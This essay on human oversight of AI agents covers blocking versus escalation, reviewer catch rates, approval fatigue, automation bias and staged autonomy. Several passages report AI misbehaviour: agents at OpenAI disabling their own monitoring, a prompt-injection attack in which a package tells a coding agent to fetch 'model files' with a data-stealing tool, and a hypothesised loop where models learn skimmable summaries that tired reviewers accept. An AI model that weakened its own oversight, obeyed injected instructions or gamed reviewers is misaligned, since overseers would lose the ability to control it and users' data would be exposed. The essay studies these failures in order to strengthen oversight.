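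Contesting a block can still be awkward. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, after which the same text may trigger another fallback. For some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before the model writes anything. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but it also charges users whose innocent questions are blocked by mistake.

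### One verdict and three responses in POLAR

A company can judge whether an action is risky separately from deciding what to do about it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to customer service agents, using a check that measures only whether someone could undo an action.

A person first writes down, for each of the agent's tools, what would reverse it. The score depends on the kind of reversal:

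- If another action exactly undoes this one, or the action can be undone under a condition that currently holds, the score is *w*, the author's confidence in that entry.
- If another action undoes it at some loss, such as a fee, the score is *w*(1 − loss).
- If the action uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

At a confidence of 0.9, a reversal that loses 10% of the value scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that loses 20% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When several steps are needed, the lowest score counts, because one irreversible step is enough to prevent a full recovery. POLAR treats anything below 0.80 as too hard to undo.

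Any of three policies can then act on that verdict. The veto policy blocks the action. The consent policy checks the customer's last three messages for a word such as "yes" or "okay", and if it finds none, it holds the action and asks for confirmation. The advisory policy lets the action run and writes a log entry. These roughly correspond to blocking, escalating and flagging.

The consent policy is a weak form of escalation for a retailer because it asks the customer, who can confirm that she wants a $4,000 refund but has no authority to approve it. The policy's word search might also mistake "Okay, what are my options?" for consent, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated it.

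The veto was tested with six AI models acting as agents for simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. In the main test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, handled airline requests. Its average score for completing tasks correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.351 without a check to 0.462 with the veto. But the veto improved the average in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry.

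| Model and industry | No check | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.541 |

The veto generally did worse with stronger agents, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes for it to prevent. In retail, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which make up much of what customers ask a shop for. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them. POLAR gave these actions a score of 0 because they have effects outside the system.

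Many of those returns were probably legitimate. The log doesn't label which of its 1,745 blocked actions were harmful or unauthorised, so Kang and colleagues say it can't be used to calculate the rate of wrong blocks. The task scores don't measure prevented harm either.

The reversibility score may have contributed little even to the airline gain. When the check accepted only exact reversals, of which the airline system has none, it blocked nearly every action that would change something. The improvement was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A crude rule against changing bookings might therefore have done as well.

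Kang and colleagues withheld the results that would have shown which of the three policies works best. Their archived averages for the consent and advisory policies conflicted with the table they had submitted, and the detailed records needed to resolve the discrepancy were missing. POLAR therefore shows that the same verdict can be used with three different responses, but a company still has to find out for itself which one to choose.

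### When a block is worth its cost

Blocking makes most sense when a person couldn't react in time and couldn't repair the damage afterwards. At the bank Citigroup, a trader mistakenly entered a huge basket of share orders, and the software responded with 711 messages in a single pop-up. The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings, but two hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, stopped $248 billion of the orders.

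The rest of the basket could still go forward, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says more than £1 billion of erroneous orders reached the market. Global Trading's *FCA fines Citi £27.8m for systems and controls failures* reports the regulator's finding that Citi had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The trader was a person, but an AI agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake. The retailer's hourly cap on refunds is a hard block of this kind, since it works even if nobody notices a warning.

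Supporters of blocking also value its consistency. A fixed rule applies the same way to the last request of the day as to the first, and Anthropic found that Claude Code's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted. But classifiers are less consistent on ambiguous requests, as Yang and colleagues found when they resubmitted the same actions. Consistency also doesn't help when the rule is wrong or out of date.

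The main drawback of blocking is that it also stops good outputs. A company can easily overlook this because a customer who gives up on a valid claim leaves less trace than a wrong payment, which appears in the accounts. The retailer can estimate the loss by reading a random sample of blocked cases each week. It can also test a new rule by recording what the rule would block before switching it on. Suppose a rule against paying new cards would have stopped 60 refunds a day, and an employee finds that 50 of them were for honest customers whose old cards had expired. The retailer should then escalate those refunds instead, since blocking is worthwhile only when an output is very likely to be wrong or when reviewers catch few errors.

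Frequent wrong blocks also encourage workarounds. The Yale team found that researchers who reported better acceptance of blocks credited it to involving users, revising the design and responding quickly to complaints. In one study, they attributed it to how rarely the block appeared. This suggests the retailer should keep its list of blocks short and drop those that its clerks regularly have to undo.

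The objection that a rule can't judge context is harder to answer. A person who can override the block supplies that judgement, but if she is also the person who wants the action, she may click through the block, as the Citigroup trader did. Sending the override to someone else, such as a pharmacist, makes a reflexive approval less likely but a delay more likely. The retailer can accept a long delay before disclosing another customer's address, because no customer needs it urgently. It can block a large refund at night, when no manager is on duty, and escalate the case at eight in the morning.

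## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

A manager can still approve an escalated refund by mistake. Most of the retailer's figures are based on reviewers catching 80% of the errors they see. If reviewers caught 25% or less, escalation would never be the cheapest response. In recent experiments with AI agents, people caught between 14% and 76% of the bad actions they were shown.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

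Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

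The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%, right-hand column), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Having a tester check the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

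Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the hastier ones. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

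Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision to promote it. The testers had little to lose if a command destroyed the project, and a developer whose own work was at risk would probably check more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier does much worse on ambiguous requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in the March tests auto mode stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so overblocking is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

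Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download some "model files" before running its tests, using a tool that actually steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

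Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes changes to live systems is consistent with the experiment if the reviewer knows the system and has only a few changes to read, but it would be poor advice for someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

### Serious harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, which partly addresses the objection that testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

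Harm at least that severe occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts that would rule this out.

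### Higher catch rates in two smaller studies

People did better when the actions were described in plain language and the session was short. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

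About 79% of respondents refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport. Some approvals of the call were probably not mistakes, since a traveller may be glad that somebody checked the flight.

A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had judged to need human review, which included all seven that went too far. Reviewers in this group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time and approved them otherwise.

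In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent fills a spreadsheet with the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can't tell that anything is wrong without knowing how the agent made the file.

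| Study | Reviewers | How often a bad action came up | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 members of the public | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 75.8% |

The studies used different people, tasks and definitions of a bad action, so the table can't show why catch rates differed. But the rates were lowest where bad actions were rarest, and bad actions are usually rare at work.

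### Approval fatigue in everyday software work

People who review AI-written code for open-source projects approve more of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

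Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, so they can't rule out that it improved, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments. Their best evidence against this is that approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better code should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. The study makes a good case that familiarity lowers scrutiny, but it doesn't show how many more faults reviewers missed as a result.

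Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions this way more often than the rest, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check closely.

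Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

A company could misread this behaviour as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. If the retailer's clerks approve every refund of a certain kind, the retailer should check a sample of them before concluding that the approvals are unnecessary.

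### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a target much more often when it seldom appears, even if the images are no harder to search. When 10% or fewer of the images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% of the targets or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Mind wandering may be one reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

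Professionals face much lower rates than that. Breast-cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to the effect.

If the finding carries over from images to refund decisions, which nobody has tested, the retailer's automatic check helps in two ways. Errors make up one in 50 of all 10,000 decisions but more than a quarter of the marked ones, so a clerk who reads only the marked decisions has less to read and more reason to expect an error.

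In the weekly audit of unmarked decisions, by contrast, only about one case in 500 contains an error, and people are worst at finding errors when they are this rare. The auditor's count will probably be too low, which will make the automatic check look better than it is.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also miss common errors, because the AI's answer influences their own. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

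| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate, and even the most experienced readers caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help that right ones give. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and users might lose trust in a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

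Experience protected readers better against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Nine readers are too few to establish how much experience is enough.

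Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make them trust the AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with help from an AI model that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the help didn't make them more accurate, because they gave the AI's answers too little weight. Reviewers lack a way to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

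### Reviewers who add their own bias

A reviewer may overrule the AI for bad reasons. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real job or loan applicants, and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

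Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants with the generic AI followed it as readily as those with the fair AI followed theirs, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women. Their stated preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it, so the final decisions reflected both their biases and the AI's.

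Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm, because most participants would have earned more by always following it. Yet the generic AI had considerable influence, pushing their choices towards men. Requiring a human decision did not remove the AI's discrimination, and overriding the AI did not reliably make the outcome fairer. A company therefore has to audit overrides as well as approvals. If the retailer's clerks reverse refusals more often for customers with familiar surnames, an audit of the assistant alone will not reveal it.

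### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 studies from 2020 to 2023 that compared human-AI teams with people and AI working alone. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Teams lost accuracy when making decisions and gained when creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022–23, so it was reasonable to hope the problem was fading.

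The newest synthesis doesn't support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. They measure differences in standard deviations, which puts scores from different tests on one scale.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
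| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis allow the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. But the result agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

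Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and those who gained most were good at questioning the model, checking its errors and judging when to rely on it. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that pattern may reflect other differences between the experiments.

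The average loss matters for oversight because a reviewer can also make correct outputs wrong. Suppose a clerk reviews all 10,000 refund decisions, corrects 60% of the 200 wrong ones and wrongly reverses 2% of the rest. She fixes 120 errors and creates 196, so the result is worse than the assistant's decisions alone. If she is equally accurate but reviews only the 670 decisions that the check marks, she fixes 108 errors and creates about 10, so the result is better than the assistant's alone.

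Oversight can still be worthwhile where it lowers average accuracy, if the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes. Preventing one wrongful account closure may justify several $40 mistakes. The pooled studies measure performance on ordinary tasks and provide little evidence about rare disasters.

### Remedies for weak review

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Recording a decision before seeing the AI's output plausibly keeps a reviewer from anchoring on it, but the evidence is indirect. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which one handed over to the other. This supports forming an independent view, but it doesn't test whether that view has to come first. Radiologists in the MASAI trial looked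 at each scan before they saw the AI's marks, but every reader in the AI group worked that way, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

#### Planting known errors

Planted test cases have better experimental support. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained one. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays through one round. Each extra display contained a T, which the computer pointed out after the student answered. These students then found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. The others, who got 50 extra displays in a single batch, improved about as much.

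The scattered displays raised the share of all displays containing a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the benefit came from Ts seeming more common rather than from the feedback. The planted targets also had to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often.

The retailer should therefore plant every kind of error it wants its clerks to catch. If it plants only obvious fraud, the clerks may get better at spotting fraud but still approve refusals of valid claims. Planting errors at the rate Becker and colleagues used would give the clerks a fifth more to read.

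Even a small number of planted errors would let the retailer measure its catch rate instead of assuming 80%. If clerks catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. Airports test screeners in a similar way by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or a different task when they miss test cases, but warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

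Becker and colleagues list several simpler ideas that failed to solve the problem in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

#### Rotation and breaks

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, while Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and shared shifts. Neither paper tests these measures. Anthropic's figures suggest they would help somewhat but not enough. Even if every tester had stayed as alert as at the start of a session, they would have blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Rotation also has a drawback, because a clerk who moves on every week doesn't learn what a normal claim for a broken sofa looks like.

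#### Better screens

Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

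The last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to compare this with the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers missed 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens.

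Half of the requests were unsafe, so these reviewers expected to see unsafe ones. Someone who sees one bad request a week may not read the extra facts. Reviewers also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, so those screens suit a $4,000 refund more than a $40 one.

An interface can make reviewing more bearable without making it more accurate. Faas and colleagues gave eight tutors six new features, including ways to share interesting chats with one another, message students directly and receive comments on their feedback. The sharing feature created a sense of community, and most tutors rated their mastery of the task higher than before. The study measured the tutors' experience but didn't count errors, so it can't show whether happier tutors caught more of them. Still, boredom plausibly causes missed errors, and tutors who doubt that their comments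 matter have little reason to read closely.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues think the design of AI agents causes much of this failure. An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than its user can follow, so she starts approving them on trust. As she does less of the work herself, she loses both the skill to judge it and her sense of what is going on. She needs both most when something unusual goes wrong and she has to step in. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983.

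They also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat reviewers' approval as a sign of success and train models on it, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. Reviewers would then become even less attentive.

Their position paper draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation. The decline during Anthropic's sessions and the trend that Yu and colleagues found both fit the claim about attention. Neither study measured whether reviewers had lost skill, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

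One reply is to leave routine approvals to automated checks. Anthropic's experiment is the strongest argument for this, and Hossain and colleagues add some support. They built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on one agent, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. Completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 in 120. The monitor relied on complete records of the agent's actions, which a real company may not have.

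Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this reply, since their own remedies include automated checks and limits that save human attention for judgement calls. But they don't think better tools are enough. If automated checks settle every routine case, reviewers get less practice and the cases left to them are harder. Yan's study shows how that can go wrong, since the model referred every overreaching action to people, who still approved 46% of them.

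Automated checks should therefore take over routine approvals, but the people who back them up need a different job from rereading the same commands. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases that the monitor can't decide and stating what evidence is missing. At the retailer, a clerk might receive a refund claim with the note "no delivery date on file", so she knows what to find out. Mitchell and colleagues would also have her regularly do some of the work without AI, so that she can still recognise a bad refund.

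## Giving an AI system more or less autonomy over time

A retailer launching a refund assistant has no record of the assistant's errors, so it might begin by having a clerk approve every decision. After a few months, it has thousands of checked decisions and can use them to judge which kinds still need her approval. If it then has her observe some kinds instead of approving them, any errors in those decisions will take effect without her approval.

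Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, several of whom expected to give AI more autonomy over time. One, an engineering consultant in the energy sector, said that people always need to be in the loop at the start, and that a company can "incrementally release the human" as confidence builds. Bosch and colleagues don't treat more autonomy as a goal in itself. They hypothesize that a company takes dangerous risks when an AI has more authority than the checks on it can support, and creates needless friction when the checks are much stronger than the authority requires.

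### Evidence for more autonomy

The retailer should look at the error rate for each type of request, because an average can hide the rates that matter. Suppose the assistant's 200 daily errors divide as follows.

| Type of request | Requests a day | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Average cost of an error | Average cost of releasing a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within the window | 8,000 | 80 | 1% | $40 | $0.40 |
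| Damage claim | 1,500 | 60 | 4% | $150 | $6.00 |
| Late return | 500 | 60 | 12% | $40 | $4.80 |

A review costs $2, so the retailer should release decisions on ordinary returns without review and keep reviewing the rest. That cuts review time from 333 hours a day to 67. The average cost of releasing a decision across all 10,000 requests is only $1.46, so a manager who saw only that figure would have released everything, including the damage claims.

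The error rates should come from random audits, since clerks' corrections don't include the errors they miss. If clerks catch 80% of errors and correct 1% of decisions, the true error rate is 1.25%. The rule of three gives the number of error-free checks needed to support a given claim about the error rate.

Past failures also need sorting by severity. If one of the 80 wrong decisions on ordinary returns sent a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer should find the cause before it releases any more of them, however low the error rate. Being able to undo mistakes also matters, because it limits the harm from granting autonomy too early. *Separating Capability from Permission* adds that even an accurate agent shouldn't have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

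Several proposals turn these criteria into procedures. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets autonomy separately for each of an agent's skills. Raising it requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while the system lowers it automatically if quality falls. This difference makes sense because withdrawing autonomy by mistake mostly adds review time, while wrongly granting it lets errors through until someone notices.

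*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a software team that lets an agent install routine updates alone but requires an approved plan for any change to the login system. After a quarter, the updates have run without incident but two login changes have raised serious questions, so the team loosens control over the updates but not the login system. However, a quarter without incident is weak evidence if there were few updates. Sixty updates without a fault would show only that the fault rate is probably below 5%, and only if someone would have noticed a fault.

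Evidence can also be out of date or about the wrong thing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) rules out expired evidence and warns that skill at analysis doesn't establish skill at carrying out actions. If clerks have been sending the refunds the assistant drafted, their records show how well it judges claims, but not whether it can use the payment system safely. Results from a test environment may not carry over to real customers either.

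Strict standards may show that few systems are ready for more autonomy. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) specifies the evidence required for each of Feng's five roles when agents analyse satellite images in a crisis. It concludes that current evidence supports only the two roles with the least autonomy. Nine of the twelve benchmarks it examined don't test whether an agent declines to answer when it should, and no published study has run such an agent in shadow mode beside human analysts.

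### Utah's stages for prescription renewals

Utah has set numerical conditions for letting AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a plan for a company called Legion in which a doctor checks the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. If the doctor agrees with the AI more than 98% of the time, the next 1,000 prescriptions go to the pharmacy first and doctors check them afterwards. If agreement in that stage is above 99%, only monthly random samples are checked from then on. Oversight thus moves from escalation to flagging and then to release with an audit.

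Requiring more accuracy as the safeguard weakens is sensible, but 250 cases is a small sample. The AI could pass with four disagreements, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate from about 0.4% to 4%. Rare harms are even harder to rule out, because even 1,250 cases without a serious injury would show only that such injuries probably occur in fewer than 1 in 400 cases.

Another company, Doctronic, began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and no reported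 disagreement between the AI and doctors was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post that relays figures published by the radio station KUER, describes how Doctronic's stages apply separately to each group of medicines. A good record on asthma inhalers therefore doesn't give the AI autonomy over diabetes drugs. Separate stages also slow progress, since patients made only 2,317 requests in the first nine months and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. That would fall short of Legion's 98%, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

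A combined agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake the AI made. If doctors disagree with 30 decisions in 1,000, the AI may have renewed 30 prescriptions it should have refused, or refused 30 harmless ones. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) therefore calls for separate monthly agreement rates for acceptances and denials. It also lets the state end the arrangement at any time.

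### When to move back

A company should decide in advance what will make it reduce an assistant's autonomy. Otherwise, during an incident, the people who benefit from the time saved will be arguing about whether to reduce it. The retailer might use these triggers.

| Trigger | Why the earlier evidence no longer holds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The audits tested the old version | Run the new version in shadow mode and keep the old one in charge until the results are in |
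| New task or policy | Nobody knows the error rate | A clerk approves each decision of that type |
| Serious incident | Testing missed a way to fail | Stop that type of action, find the cause and test again |
| Rise in overrides | The assistant, the customers or the reviewers have changed | Hold the affected type while a second reviewer rereads a sample |

The override rate can be a misleading trigger for changing a system's autonomy, because it can change when the system's accuracy hasn't. Overrides may rise because a new clerk is stricter, or fall because clerks have stopped reading the outputs. Planting errors and checking how many the clerks catch can help to distinguish these cases from real changes in accuracy.

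*Soei* (2026) proposes automatically lowering a coding agent's autonomy when its measured performance worsens, for instance after a model upgrade. This is harder for the retailer, because moving ordinary returns back to approval would create 267 hours of work a day, enough for 33 people it no longer employs. For a category this large, it needs another fallback, such as restoring the previous model version or limiting payments until it has found the fault.

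OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control, then restored limited access. The staff who first used the model were in effect testing it, which is a good reason to start with a small group.

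An agent must not be able to change its own oversight, because it may take a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring. Agents did this in two incidents at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Whether experienced users oversee better

Users also change an agent's autonomy without any formal review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user stops it.

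Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change in how they oversee the agent. Beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. That could be the right amount of intervention if most steps are fine.

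In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. In other cases, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they correct the agent or supply context in only about 3% of turns.

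The rise could have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

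The study therefore shows that oversight changes with experience, but not that it improves. Showing improvement would require measuring how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they stopped in time. Users may lose little by giving up individual approvals, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands through such approvals. But interrupting works only while somebody is watching, and the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. In software that uses Anthropic's models directly, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

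In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes in the morning. He can't interrupt the agent while he is asleep, but he can reject the changes. Reviewing them in the morning is reasonable oversight of the code, but it comes too late to prevent anything else the agent did overnight.

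### Permissions that build up unnoticed

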